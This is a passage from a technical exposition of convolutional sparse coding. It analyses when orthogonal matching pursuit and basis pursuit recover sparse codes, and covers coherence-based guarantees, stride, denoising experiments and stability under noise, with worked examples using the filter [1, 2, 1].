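OMP picks position 1, where there is no copy, because that atom overlaps heavily with both of the real atoms. The refit gives it the coefficient 4/3. In the new residual, the inner products at positions 0 and 2 drop to 7/6 − 8/9 = 5/18, while those at positions 3 and 9 are larger, at 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9, so OMP picks a wrong position again.

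By hand calculation, OMP next takes positions 3 and 9, then 4 and 8, then 6, bringing it to six wrong atoms in a row. The four remaining atoms, at positions 0, 2, 5 and 7, have exactly the same inner product with the residual, 2/87, so rounding errors or the order in which the atoms are stored will decide which it takes next. If OMP takes position 0 or 2, it takes the other one next, the refit sets the six wrong coefficients to zero, and OMP has found the true code after eight steps instead of two. Elvira and colleagues call this delayed recovery. If it takes position 5 or 7, it takes the other one next and stops at a different code, with 1 on every odd position and −1 on positions 4, 6 and 8. That code reproduces the signal perfectly but has eight non-zeros.

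BP recovers the true code for this signal. D maps only multiples of the alternating vector to zero, so every code for the signal has, for some number t, the value 1 + t at positions 0 and 2, t at the other even positions, and −t at the odd ones. The sum of absolute values is 2|1 + t| + 8|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, the true code.

The same argument covers any code with s non-zeros, whatever their positions and values. Adding t times the alternating vector reduces the absolute sum by at most s|t| on the support and increases it by (10 − s)|t| elsewhere, so BP recovers every code with fewer than five non-zeros. At five it can fail, as with the constant signal from the previous section, where the code on the odd positions, the code on the even positions and every mixture of the two have the same absolute sum. On a longer circle of even length N, the threshold of five becomes N/2. A code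 with two non-zeros per stripe has at most 2N/5 in all, so BP recovers it.

For this filter, the exact limit for both BP and uniqueness is two nonzeros per stripe, so BP recovers every code that the stripe count can guarantee is unique. OMP is reliable only up to one nonzero per stripe, which is also the theorem's limit.

The BP proof is slack here because it allows a single coefficient of Δ to hold up to μ/(1 + μ) = 2/5 of the mass in its stripe. In the alternating vector, all five coefficients of a stripe have the same size, so each holds only 1/5. The OMP proof's estimate for wrong atoms is tight, since the atom at position 1 reaches the worst case of kμ = 4/3.

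With eleven samples, every signal has only one code, so BP has only one feasible solution. OMP still picks position 1 first.

Tropp introduced a test for whether OMP and BP recover every code on a given support, and Elvira and colleagues restate it. For each atom outside the support, the test uses the combination of support atoms closest to it. If the absolute values of the coefficients in that combination sum to less than 1 for every outside atom, OMP and BP recover every code on the support. If not, some choice of coefficients on the support makes OMP pick a wrong atom at the first step. For the support {0, 2}, the combination closest to the atom at position 1 has coefficient 4/7 on each support atom. These sum to 8/7, so the test fails. Passing the test is necessary and sufficient for OMP but only sufficient for BP, which succeeds on {0, 2} even though the test fails.

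### When the filter is smooth

The failure at position 1 is typical of smooth filters, and [1, 2, 1] is a coarse version of a Gaussian. Elvira and colleagues study dictionaries in which a filter may sit at any real-valued position. If the signal is the sum of two Gaussians with positive coefficients, OMP never picks either true position at its first step. The inner product of the signal with the filter, as a function of the filter's position, is a sum of two smooth bumps. At the top of one bump the other still has a slope, so the maximum is not at either true position.

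The result depends on the top of the bump being smooth. Elvira and colleagues also analyse filters whose inner product falls off on either side of a sharp corner, for example as exp(−distance). Adding a small slope does not move the maximum away from such a corner. On a line, OMP then recovers any k copies in k steps, whatever their coefficients and however close together they are. The coherence guarantee does not cover this case. When copies can sit arbitrarily close together, their inner products come arbitrarily close to 1, so μ = 1 and the coherence threshold is 1, which excludes even a single copy. However, these filters are a very special family, and the result does not carry over unchanged to two or more dimensions.

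There are sharper results for BP with a single known filter, a problem that arises in reflection seismology. Geophysicists send a pulse into the ground and record its echoes from the boundaries between rock layers, so the recording is roughly a sum of shifted copies of the pulse. In the 1970s and 1980s they began to locate the echoes by minimising the sum of absolute coefficients, which often worked perfectly on clean data. Bernstein and Fernandez-Granda (2017), in *Deconvolution of Point Sources*, explained why for two filters, the Gaussian and the Ricker wavelet (a standard model of the seismic pulse). They proved that the convex method recovers the copies exactly if they are far enough apart relative to the filter's width σ and each has at least two suitably placed samples near it. The theorem applies directly to BP when the copies lie on a known grid.

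On a fine grid, the coherence theorem covers only codes with a single nonzero coefficient for such a filter. Two Gaussians shifted by a tenth of σ have inner product exp(−0.0025), about 0.9975, so the threshold is barely above 1. The theorem of Bernstein and Fernandez-Granda depends instead on the distance between the copies present in the signal, so it can still apply when the dictionary contains nearly identical unused atoms.

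Recovery requires some separation between spikes, because Bernstein and Fernandez-Granda show that two quite different sets of spikes can become almost identical once a Gaussian has blurred them. In their numerical experiments, the necessary distance was about σ or more. *A Sampling Theorem for Deconvolution in Two Dimensions* (2020) extends the exact recovery result to images, for sampling grids whose spacing is slightly less than σ. These theorems are for one known filter and do not address the short ambiguities between filters that arise when there are several.

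### How far the pursuits get in practice

To see how OMP and BP behave beyond the guarantee, Papyan and colleagues ran both on the two-filter dictionary from the previous section, whose coherence is 0.09. They drew codes with 1 to 300 non-zeros, placed at random, with values from a normal distribution. They ran 500 trials at each number of non-zeros and counted a trial as a success only if the algorithm returned the whole true code.

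Both algorithms succeeded with far more than the guaranteed six non-zeros per stripe, and Papyan and colleagues describe their own bound as "far from being tight". They report that in a later run with a little noise, BP stopped finding the full support once the stripe sparsity went past 20, while OMP kept finding it up to 40.

A gap of this kind is normal for a worst-case theorem, which has to hold for every support and every set of coefficients. In the two-copy example, suppose the copies stay at positions 0 and 2 but their coefficients vary. OMP's first pick is wrong only if the two coefficients have the same sign and the smaller is more than two-thirds of the larger. In all other cases it finds both copies in two steps. The failures rule out a worst-case guarantee for this support, but if the coefficients are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, they occur only about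 one time in eight.

The sizes of the coefficients are a likely reason that OMP did better than BP in the noisy run even though the small example favours BP. Schnass (2018), in *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation*, found that OMP tends to do better when the coefficients differ widely in size and BP when they are about equal. Papyan and colleagues drew their coefficients at random from a continuous range, so the sizes varied. The two copies in the small example have equal coefficients, which is the bad case for OMP.

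### Average-case guarantees

An average-case theorem draws part of the problem at random, usually the signs of the coefficients or the support, and bounds the probability that the algorithm fails. In the OMP proof, a wrong atom's correlation could include k interference terms of size μc, all with the same sign, for a total of kμc. With random signs these terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √k · μc. Requiring this to stay below c allows k to grow like 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. For μ = 0.01, this raises the limit on k from 100 to 10,000, before constants.

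The constants and logarithms matter a great deal, however. Schnass gives the known result for BP and a general dictionary of K atoms. If the signs are random and the atoms of the support are not too close to being dependent, BP recovers a code with S non-zeros with probability at least 1 − 2/K, provided that

16μ²S log K ≤ 1.

For the dictionary in the experiment, with K = 1,280 and μ = 0.09, the condition allows S = 1, while the worst-case theorem allows six non-zeros in every stripe. S also counts the non-zeros in the whole signal, so this result has the same defect as the classical theorem for convolutional codes.

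Average-case results for OMP took longer. At each step the residual depends on which atoms OMP has already picked, and S non-zeros allow 2^S possible partial supports. When the coefficients are equally large, the random signs determine the order in which OMP picks atoms, and no partial support can be ruled out. Schnass avoids this problem by assuming that the sorted coefficients shrink by a factor α < 1 from one to the next, so that OMP picks them in roughly descending order. OMP then succeeds with high probability for S up to the order of (1 − α)/(μ² log K).

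This assumption suits a short signal better than a long one. If each of 3,000 coefficients is only one percent smaller than the one before, the smallest is about 10¹³ times smaller than the largest. A long recording would probably have loud and quiet strokes throughout, with no such decay.

Papyan and colleagues named an average-case analysis of the convolutional model as future work in 2017, and few results since then have supplied one. The closest is by Murray and Tanner (2018), in *Towards an understanding of CNNs*, who keep the stripe count and make the signs random. They prove that the permitted number of non-zeros per stripe grows like 1/μ². Their theorem is for thresholding, though, the one-step pursuit that simply keeps the atoms with the largest inner products, and it does not cover OMP or BP. In the noiseless case with equal coefficients, the permitted stripe sparsity is

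1 / (8μ² log(2mN/δ)),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For the same dictionary and a failure probability of five percent this is about 1.4, so again it covers one non-zero per stripe. On a signal of 10,000 samples, the formula overtakes ½(1 + 1/μ) only when μ is below about 0.018. Two filters cannot reach such a low coherence unless they are more than 700 samples long.

So no theorem yet explains why OMP and BP do as well as they do on convolutional codes with twenty or more non-zeros per stripe. Other conditions in the literature are also worst-case. *Convolutional Sparse Coding Fast Approximation with Application to Seismic Reflectivity Estimation* (2021) derives one for a faster approximate method. Under this condition, the ratio of the smallest to the largest coefficient must exceed a limit. With a coherence of 0.09, the limit is 0.41 for a sparsity of two and 0.72 for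 three. For four it is above 1, so no code can satisfy the condition.

Even a strong average-case theorem would depend on an assumption about the support that is hard to check. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that choosing the support at random permits much milder conditions on coherence but is difficult to justify for real signals. For example, drum strokes fall on the beat, and edges in an image line up along the outlines of objects. A worst-case theorem covers far fewer non-zeros, but it holds wherever they occur.

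### Solving the global problem locally

The theorem for BP concerns a single problem over the whole signal, and for a long signal that linear program is too big for a general-purpose solver. Most methods for convolutional sparse coding avoid this by working in the frequency domain, where convolution becomes multiplication. Papyan and colleagues show that small operations on patches can also solve the global problem.

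The method is iterative soft thresholding, which minimises half the energy of X − DΓ plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This problem approaches BP as λ shrinks to zero. At every position, each iteration computes the inner products of the m filters with the n residual samples they would cover there. It multiplies these by a fixed step size and adds them to the m coefficients at that position. It then moves each coefficient a small fixed amount towards zero, setting it to zero if it would cross. Finally, it rebuilds the signal from all the coefficients and subtracts it from X to get the next residual.

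Each position uses only its own patch and the small table of filters, and positions affect one another only through the shared residual. With a suitable step size, the method converges to the solution of the global problem, so the recovery theorem applies to its result.

In the two-copy example, with a step size of 3/8 and a tiny λ, the first round gives position 1 the largest coefficient, about 1/2, and gives positions 0 and 2 about 7/16 each. OMP makes the same mistake at its first step. But here later rounds can shrink the coefficient at position 1, and it disappears as λ goes to zero.

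Papyan and colleagues tested the method on a signal of 300 samples, with five cosine filters of length 25 and a code with 50 non-zeros, lowering λ over the rounds. It recovered the true code, as did a second local method, which solves for every stripe separately and makes overlapping stripes agree by averaging. The second method needed fewer rounds, but each took more computation, and in their noisy tests iterative soft thresholding was significantly faster overall. This code, too, was well outside the guarantee. Five filters of length 25 cannot have a coherence below 0.128, so the theorem covers at most four non-zeros per stripe, and the average stripe here had about eight.

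Unlike these algorithms, the greedy algorithm by Plaut and Giryes is designed to keep the local count of non-zeros small. In each round, it picks non-overlapping atoms one after another and then refits all the coefficients by least squares. Plaut and Giryes also give a version that needs less computation because it computes the inner products with the dictionary only once. They derive a recovery guarantee for this version from coherence and the local count.

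## How overlap between shifted filters changes the conditions

The recovery theorem for OMP and BP depends on the dictionary only through its coherence μ. For the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6, μ is 2/3, the inner product of the filter with its copy shifted by one sample. Copies two samples apart have an inner product of only 1/6, but the theorem treats it as 2/3. The guarantee can be improved by taking the distances between atoms into account or by forbidding codes that use atoms at the closest positions.

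### Smooth filters and their shifts

Let d be a filter of unit length and Sd its copy one position later. Expanding the square ‖d − Sd‖² gives 2 − 2⟨d, Sd⟩, so

⟨d, Sd⟩ = 1 − ½‖d − Sd‖².

The entries of d − Sd are the differences between neighbouring samples of the filter. A smooth filter changes little from one sample to the next, so these differences have little energy and the inner product of d and Sd is close to 1. For [1, 2, 1]/√6, the differences are 1, 1, −1 and −1, each divided by √6. Their energy is 2/3, and the inner product is 1 minus half this energy, which is also 2/3.

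The theorem covers k non-zeros per stripe only if μ < 1/(2k − 1), so two non-zeros already require a coherence below 1/3. Smooth filters have a much higher coherence. *Geometry and Symmetry in Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution* (2019) reports a coherence very close to one for many common low-pass filters. As μ approaches 1, the threshold ½(1 + 1/μ) falls toward 1, so the theorem allows only one non-zero per stripe.

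Simon and Elad (2019) point out in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* that one non-zero per stripe is a severe limit for images. Most of a photograph is smooth, and a short code for a smooth region needs smooth filters. A constant filter of 11 by 11 pixels has an inner product of 10/11 with a copy shifted by one pixel, so the theorem allows only one non-zero among the 21 by 21 positions of a stripe. Copies that sparse can cover at most 121 of every 441 pixels, about 27 percent, and the rest of the image stays blank.

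High coherence can make thresholding, the simplest pursuit, select atoms that aren't in the signal. If a signal contains one copy of [1, 2, 1]/√6 at position 3, its inner products with the atoms are 1 at position 3, 2/3 at positions 2 and 4, and 1/6 at positions 1 and 5. Thresholding at ½ therefore returns three atoms instead of one. *Convolutional Sparse Coding Fast Approximation with Application to Seismic Reflectivity Estimation* describes the same effect in finely sampled recordings, where thresholding can produce a group of spikes around each true one.

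### Coherence per shift

Papyan and colleagues refine the theorem by measuring coherence separately for each distance between atoms. The coherence at shift s, written μₛ, is the largest absolute inner product between two atoms whose positions differ by s samples. At shift 0 it compares different filters at the same position. The ordinary coherence μ is the largest of the μₛ. One motivation is radio, where a minimum time often separates two transmissions on the same channel, so only the larger shifts matter.

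The example has only one filter, so no two different atoms share a position and μ₀ = 0. The other values are μ₁ = 2/3 and μ₂ = 1/6, and every larger shift gives 0.

The stripe coherence ζ adds up the non-zeros of a stripe, each weighted by the coherence at its distance from the centre:

ζ = Σ nₛ μₛ, for s from −(n − 1) to n − 1,

where nₛ is the number of non-zeros at shift s from the centre. To compute it for every stripe, one slides the weights μₛ along the code, which for the example are 1/6, 2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/6. The refined theorem guarantees that OMP and BP recover the code if

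max ζ < ½(1 + μ₀).

Papyan and colleagues describe this result as generally sharper than the plain one, but they prove it only when μ = μ₀, meaning that the two most similar atoms sit at the same position. No μₛ exceeds μ, so a stripe with k non-zeros has ζ ≤ kμ. The plain condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ) gives kμ < ½(1 + μ), so ζ < ½(1 + μ), as this result requires. They consider the assumption reasonable because atoms overlap less as the shift grows. That is plausible for a large set of unrelated filters, but a smooth filter can resemble a slightly shifted copy of itself more than it resembles any other filter.

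The example shows that the refined condition can then fail even for a single atom. If the only atom is at position 3, it lies at shift 1 in the stripe centred on position 4, so ζ = 2/3. This exceeds the limit of ½(1 + 0) = ½, so the condition fails. Yet a single atom is trivial to recover, and the plain theorem covers this case.

If the spike [0, 1, 0] is added as a second filter, the two filters have inner product 2/√6, about 0.816, at the same position. This is now the largest in the dictionary, so μ = μ₀ and the limit rises to 0.908. The lone atom now meets the refined condition. So do copies placed three positions apart, whose largest stripe coherence is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.833, although the plain theorem requires a distance of five. But extra atoms can never make recovery easier, because they give OMP more wrong choices and BP more rival codes. These codes must therefore be recoverable with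 the first filter alone, and the smaller dictionary fails the condition only because of how the proof works.

### Treating used and unused positions separately

The proof for OMP compares the atom with the largest coefficient to an atom outside the support. Other atoms in the support can interfere with both, and the published proof bounds the interference on each using the worst stripe coherence found anywhere in the code. This bound is far too large for the lone atom, because nothing interferes with it and only its unused neighbours have an overlap of 2/3 with it.

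A less wasteful condition keeps the two apart. For a given support, define two sums of absolute inner products:

- a is the largest sum that any atom of the support has with the other atoms of the support;
- b is the largest sum that any unused atom has with the atoms of the support.

OMP and BP both recover every code on this support if

a + b < 1.

For OMP, let c be the size of the largest coefficient. The atom with that coefficient has an inner product with the signal of size at least (1 − a)c, while the inner product for any unused atom has size at most bc. OMP therefore picks a support atom whenever 1 − a > b. The residual is still a combination of support atoms, so the same argument applies at every later step.

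For BP, we can use Tropp's test from the previous section. Take an unused atom d and the combination of support atoms closest to it, with weights wₜ. The difference between the two is perpendicular to every support atom, so for each support atom dₜ

wₜ + Σ ⟨dₜ, dᵤ⟩ wᵤ = ⟨dₜ, d⟩, summed over the other support atoms u.

Let W be the sum of the absolute weights. Taking absolute values in these equations and summing over t gives W ≤ b + aW, so W ≤ b/(1 − a). This bound is below 1 exactly when a + b < 1, in which case the test is passed.

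Dossal and Mallat call the ratio b/(1 − a) the weak exact recovery coefficient and use it for BP in *Sparse Spike Deconvolution with Minimum Scale*. The condition holds whenever either of the two earlier ones does. A stripe sparsity of k gives a ≤ (k − 1)μ and b ≤ kμ, which gives the plain theorem. The bounds a ≤ max ζ − μ₀ and b ≤ max ζ give the refined one.

For two copies of [1, 2, 1]/√6, the condition gives:

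| Distance between copies | a | b | a + b | Plain stripe theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 3/2 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4/3 | 3/2 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | recovery |

Copies three positions apart share no samples, so a = 0. An unused position between them lies one step from one copy and two steps from the other, so b = 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. A long row of copies with this spacing has the same values. The circle of ten samples can therefore hold three copies instead of two, and a signal of a million samples can hold 333,333 instead of 200,000.

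For OMP this spacing is the exact limit. With copies at distance two, OMP can pick the empty position between them. At distance one Tropp's test also fails, because the combination of the two copies closest to the next atom has weights −½ and 1, whose absolute values sum to more than 1. BP recovers much denser codes for this filter, so for BP the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Dossal and Mallat used the same coefficient to find safe spacings for seismic pulses. They proved that for any pulse whose Fourier transform has a continuous derivative, recovery is guaranteed when the spikes are far enough apart. They then searched for closer spikes that the convex method fails to recover, which gave a lower bound on the safe spacing. For one smooth pulse, the two bounds were equal, at 5 positions. The smallest safe spacing was 6 for a pulse with 5/6 of its frequency range and 8 for one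 with 2/3, since a narrower frequency range makes the pulse wider in time. At half the range, the bounds were no longer equal, and the smallest safe spacing was either 11 or 12.

On fine grids, the condition fails unless the true atoms are far apart. An unused atom right beside a true one has an inner product of almost 1 with it, so b alone is close to the limit of 1. For two Gaussians of width σ on a grid with steps of σ/10, the nearest unused atom contributes 0.9975, which leaves 0.0025 for the other overlaps. The two copies must therefore be at least 5.3σ apart. On a grid ten times finer, the required separation rises to about 6.7σ, although the signal has not changed.

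Gaussians are a mild case because their overlaps shrink quickly with distance. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (2012) works out the required spacing for recovering fine detail from low frequencies only, where overlaps shrink slowly. This spacing grows with the cube of the refinement factor, the number of grid points per measurement. At a factor of ten, the formula gives about 750 grid positions, but the paper also derives a sufficient spacing of 40 by another method.

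In *Sparse Recovery Beyond Compressed Sensing*, Bernstein, Liu and colleagues (2019) therefore drop the limit on the sum of overlaps near the true atoms. There, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1, provided that it curves downwards on both sides of its peak. Further away, it must decay. Under these conditions, a minimum separation between the true positions suffices for convex recovery, however fine the grid is. Their theory also covers atoms that are not shifted copies of one another, such as the patterns that brain sources at different locations produce in scalp electrodes.

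### Stride

One can also remove the close positions by using a dictionary with stride s, which allows filters only at every s-th position. Convolutional neural networks commonly do this to save computation. Papyan and colleagues, in their work on such networks, point out that it also helps in theory, because removing the most similar shifts tends to lower the coherence, and a stripe shrinks from (2n − 1)m coefficients to (2⌈n/s⌉ − 1)m, where ⌈n/s⌉ is n/s rounded up.

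With stride 2, the example keeps only the atoms at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Neighbouring atoms are now two samples apart, so the coherence falls from 2/3 to 1/6 and the threshold rises from 1.25 to ½(1 + 6) = 3.5. A stripe contains 2·2 − 1 = 3 atoms, which is below the threshold, so every code satisfies the theorem's condition, even one with no zeros.

A guarantee that allows this many non-zeros has little to do with sparsity, because the five atoms are linearly independent and each signal they can build has only one code. Papyan and colleagues used a similar dictionary in an experiment, with a single Meyer wavelet of length 29 and stride 6. Its coherence is 0.000244, which gives a threshold of about 2,050 non-zeros per stripe, though each stripe has only nine coefficients.

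The drawback of keeping only every second shift is that fewer signals have a code, and the code no longer follows every shift of the signal. Suppose a recording consists of one copy of [1, 2, 1]/√6 at position 2, and we start the recorder one sample earlier, so that the copy lands on position 3. The dictionary no longer has an atom there. The best approximation uses all five remaining atoms, with weights of 17/29 on the two neighbours, −3/29 on the next two and 1/29 on the last, and it misses 19/87 of the signal's energy, about 22 percent. A shift by two samples only moves the single non-zero to the next place in the code.

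Adding filters can repair this, but it can also raise the coherence again. With stride 2, the filters [1, 2, 1, 0]/√6 and [0, 1, 2, 1]/√6 together produce all ten of the original atoms, so the coherence returns to 2/3. If a pattern is needed at every position, training can produce shifted versions of it as separate filters. Stride lowers the coherence of a given set of filters, but a set learned under stride may still have high coherence.

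### Evidence from natural images

Convolutional sparse coding removed noise from photographs much worse than the older method of coding overlapping patches separately and averaging them. Simon and Elad attributed this to the coherence of smooth filters and proposed stride as the remedy. The model had done well at separating texture from smooth areas, fusing images and increasing resolution, but in those tasks other methods handled the smooth part of the image first, and the data had little noise.

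They tested this on twelve standard images with added noise, using a fixed dictionary of 11 by 11 cosine filters with about twice as many filters as pixels in a patch. A grid with stride q can be placed over an image in q² ways, so they coded each image once per placement and averaged the results. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a gain of 3 dB means about half the squared error. At a medium noise level, PSNR rose from 25.78 dB at stride 1 to 28.88 dB at stride 10, compared with 28.73 dB for patch averaging. At all four noise levels, strides 9 and 10 beat patch averaging and stride 1 had the lowest PSNR.

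Coherence may not explain the improvement, because larger strides also average more estimates, from one at stride 1 to a hundred at stride 10. Simon and Elad argue that averaging should help because a sparse pursuit looks for the single most probable code, whereas the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted average over all possible supports. Averaging over shifted grids roughly approximates this weighted average, and patch averaging is the special case in which the stride equals the filter length.

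The recovery theorem does not explain the gain either. Changing the stride does not change the inner products between different filters at the same position, so the coherence never falls below μ₀. In the usual constructions of a twice-redundant cosine dictionary, filters of neighbouring frequency have inner products above 0.4. The threshold is then below 1.75, so at every stride in the experiment the theorem guarantees recovery only for codes with at most one non-zero per stripe.

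Learning the filters reduced the penalty for stride 1 from about 3 decibels to less than 0.4. Simon and Elad trained a network, CSCNet, that imitates iterative soft thresholding with 175 learned filters and a learned threshold for each. On a different image set at the same noise level, it scored 28.74 decibels at stride 1, 29.11 at strides 7 and 8, and 28.9 at stride 11, where it treats patches independently. The strides ranked in the same order as before.

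Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2021), in *CDLNet*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Their network is also modeled on iterative soft thresholding, but each step has its own filters and the network does not average over shifted grids. They trained a small version with 32 filters and a large one with 169, all 7 by 7 pixels. The table compares their results with those of the fixed cosine filters at the same noise level. The image sets differ, so only the trend within a row is meaningful.

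| PSNR in decibels | Stride 1 | Stride 2 | Stride 4 | Stride 6 | Stride 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Elad, cosine filters, averaged | 25.78 | 26.11 | 27.72 | 28.50 | 28.88 |
| Janjušević and colleagues, 32 filters | 30.19 | 30.09 | 29.75 | 29.21 | – |
| Janjušević and colleagues, 169 filters | 30.37 | 30.39 | 30.28 | 29.83 | – |

On the image set that both groups used, the small network and CSCNet both scored 29.11 at this noise level. The small network had about the same number of parameters and took 9 milliseconds instead of 143. High coherence at stride 1 evidently does not prevent good denoising when the network learns its filters and thresholds. Performance may decline at large strides because the dictionary cannot represent every image. With 32 filters and stride 6, for example, there are only 32 coefficients for every 36 pixels.

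None of these experiments tests whether a pursuit finds the true code, and nobody knows the true code of a photograph. A wrong code can still give a good PSNR. Replacing an atom with an almost identical one hardly changes the image, but it changes the support. OMP's eight-atom code for the two copies of [1, 2, 1] even reproduces the signal exactly.

The coherence of learned filters depends partly on the training objective. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (2016) compared several penalties on similar atoms, using non-convolutional dictionaries trained on patches of natural images. Coherence varied with the penalty, and a common quadratic penalty tended to produce duplicate atoms.

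## How much of the guarantee survives noise

The theorems so far assume that the signal equals DΓ exactly. A microphone adds hiss and a camera adds grain, so in practice the data are

Y = DΓ + E,

where E is the noise. Write ‖E‖ for its norm, which is the square root of its energy, and suppose that ‖E‖ is at most some known number ε. Papyan and colleagues replace the search for an exact code with a search among all codes for which ‖Y − DΓ‖ ≤ ε, and take one with the smallest stripe sparsity.

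Usually many codes qualify. If a code's error is below the allowed limit, we can change a coefficient slightly and the code still fits. The positions of the non-zeros can also be ambiguous. Suppose a recording has the values 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 on samples 2 to 5, the filter is [1, 2, 1]/√6 as before, and ε = 1. A copy at position 3 with coefficient √6 gives 1, 2, 1, 0 on those samples. It is off by 0.5 at each one, so the error has energy 1. A copy at position 4 with the same coefficient gives 0, 1, 2, 1, and its error has the same energy. Both codes fit and both have one non-zero, so we cannot tell from the recording which is correct.

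Exact uniqueness is therefore gone. What we can still hope for is that every code that qualifies lies close to the true one.

### The distance to the true code

Two very different codes must not produce nearly the same signal, or a little noise could turn one into the other. The classical way to express this is the restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced in 2005. Papyan and colleagues adapt it to stripes. Their constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

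(1 − δₖ)‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖DΔ‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖Δ‖²

holds for every vector Δ whose support has stripe sparsity k. If δₖ is near 0, D almost preserves the energy of such vectors. If it is near 1, some of them almost vanish.

Computing δₖ exactly is as intractable as computing the Stripe-Spark, but the eigenvalue bounds from the uniqueness proof give δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ. For the [1, 2, 1] filter, δ₂ equals this bound of 2/3, because the Gram matrix of two neighbouring atoms has eigenvalues 1/3 and 5/3.

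The stability theorem has a short proof. Let Γ be the true code, with stripe sparsity k < ½(1 + 1/μ), and let Γ̂ be a code with the smallest stripe sparsity among those that fit Y to within ε.

1. The true code also fits to within ε, so Γ̂ has stripe sparsity at most k, and the difference Δ = Γ̂ − Γ has at most 2k.
2. DΓ and DΓ̂ are each within ε of Y, so they are within 2ε of each other, and ‖DΔ‖² ≤ 4ε².
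3. The restricted isometry property gives (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖DΔ‖².

Putting these together,

‖Γ̂ − Γ‖² ≤ 4ε² / (1 − δ₂ₖ) ≤ 4ε² / (1 − (2k − 1)μ).

When ε = 0, the distance is zero, and the result reduces to the uniqueness theorem. David Donoho, Michael Elad and Vladimir Temlyakov had proved the same inequality in 2006 with the total number of non-zeros in place of k.

The bound is exact for the ambiguous recording. With k = 1 and μ = 2/3, the bound allows a squared distance of 12ε², which is 12 here because ε = 1. One code has √6 at position 3 and the other has √6 at position 4, so their squared distance is 6 + 6 = 12.

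The bound becomes very weak near the threshold. For the two-filter dictionary with μ = 0.09, the squared error is at most 4.4ε² for one non-zero per stripe, 10.8ε² for four and 400ε² for six. A code with six non-zeros per stripe is still guaranteed to be unique without noise, but with noise the error can be up to twenty times the norm of the noise under the bound.

A solution close to the true code can also have the wrong support. In the single-filter example, a lone copy's position is certain once its coefficient exceeds about 2.7ε, because no code with one non-zero per stripe can then fit the signal without it. But the solution may still contain a second, faint copy on the other side of the circle that fits only noise. The extra copy carries no penalty, because the fullest stripe still has one non-zero.

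### OMP and the noise in one patch

An atom covers only n samples, so only the noise on those samples can change its inner product with the signal. Let ε_L be the largest norm of the noise on any patch of n samples. Since atoms have unit norm, the noise changes each inner product by at most ε_L.

This is all we need to repeat the OMP proof. If c is the size of the largest coefficient, the atom that carries it has an inner product of at least c − (k − 1)μc − ε_L with the data, and an atom outside the support has at most kμc + ε_L. OMP therefore picks a correct atom whenever

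c > 2ε_L / (1 − (2k − 1)μ).

After each refit, the residual is again a combination of true atoms plus the same noise E. Any true atom not yet chosen still has its original coefficient, so the largest remaining coefficient is never below |Γ_min|, the smallest non-zero coefficient of the true code. Requiring the inequality for |Γ_min| and solving for k gives the theorem of Papyan and colleagues. If

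k < ½(1 + 1/μ) − ε_L / (μ|Γ_min|),

then OMP, run for as many steps as the true code has non-zeros, finds exactly the right support. Its squared error is then at most ε²/(1 − (k − 1)μ). For μ = 0.09 and four non-zeros per stripe this is 1.4ε², against 10.8ε² in the stability theorem, because only the values of the coefficients can still be wrong.

The classical version uses ε, the norm of the whole noise, in place of ε_L. For a long signal, ε is much larger than ε_L. For white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each sample, filters of length 64, μ = 0.09 and four non-zeros per stripe, the table gives the typical size of ε, an upper bound on ε_L that holds with probability at least 95 percent, and the smallest coefficient that OMP is guaranteed to find under each version.

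| Signal length | ε | ε_L | Smallest coefficient using ε | Smallest coefficient using ε_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 25σ | 12σ | 137σ | 67σ |
| 64,000 | 253σ | 13σ | 1,370σ | 72σ |
| 64,000,000 | 8,000σ | 14σ | 43,000σ | 78σ |

A guarantee based on ε would not cover any ordinary drum stroke in an hour-long recording with quiet hiss, although the hiss under each stroke is no louder than in a one-second recording. ε_L also grows with length, but only a little. It grows because a longer recording has more patches, so the noisiest one gets noisier.

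Even ε_L overstates the effect of random noise. The proof only uses the inner products of the noise with the atoms, and these reach ε_L only if the noise on some patch has exactly the shape of a filter, which almost never happens with Gaussian noise. For the 1,280 atoms of the shortest signal, all the inner products stay below 4.7σ with probability at least 95 percent, so the guarantee then holds for coefficients above about 25σ instead of 67σ.

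Under Gaussian noise, the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise* (2019) explains for general dictionaries that no condition can make exact support recovery certain, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. The paper also shows that a condition based on coherence alone can't be improved much. For a wide range of sparsities and coherences, it finds a dictionary and a code for which OMP fails with high probability, even though the signal-to-noise ratio is only slightly below the paper's sufficient condition.

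The theorem assumes that OMP stops after the right number of steps, which nobody knows in advance. Papyan and colleagues mention the alternative of stopping when the residual's energy falls to ε². On a long signal this can stop OMP too early, because each fitted atom also absorbs about σ² of the noise energy. After nearly 3,000 atoms, the residual contains about 3,000σ² less noise energy than the rule allows for. A missing copy with coefficient 50σ has energy 2,500σ², so OMP can stop without finding it.

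### Basis pursuit with a penalty

BP in its original form reproduces the data exactly, noise included. The noisy version, basis pursuit denoising, is the penalised problem that iterative soft thresholding solves, with Y in place of X and a fixed penalty weight λ. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the true code has stripe sparsity at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ) and λ = 4ε_L, then

- the minimiser is unique and uses no atom outside the true support;
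- each of its coefficients is within 7.5ε_L of the true one, so it contains every true atom whose coefficient exceeds 7.5ε_L.

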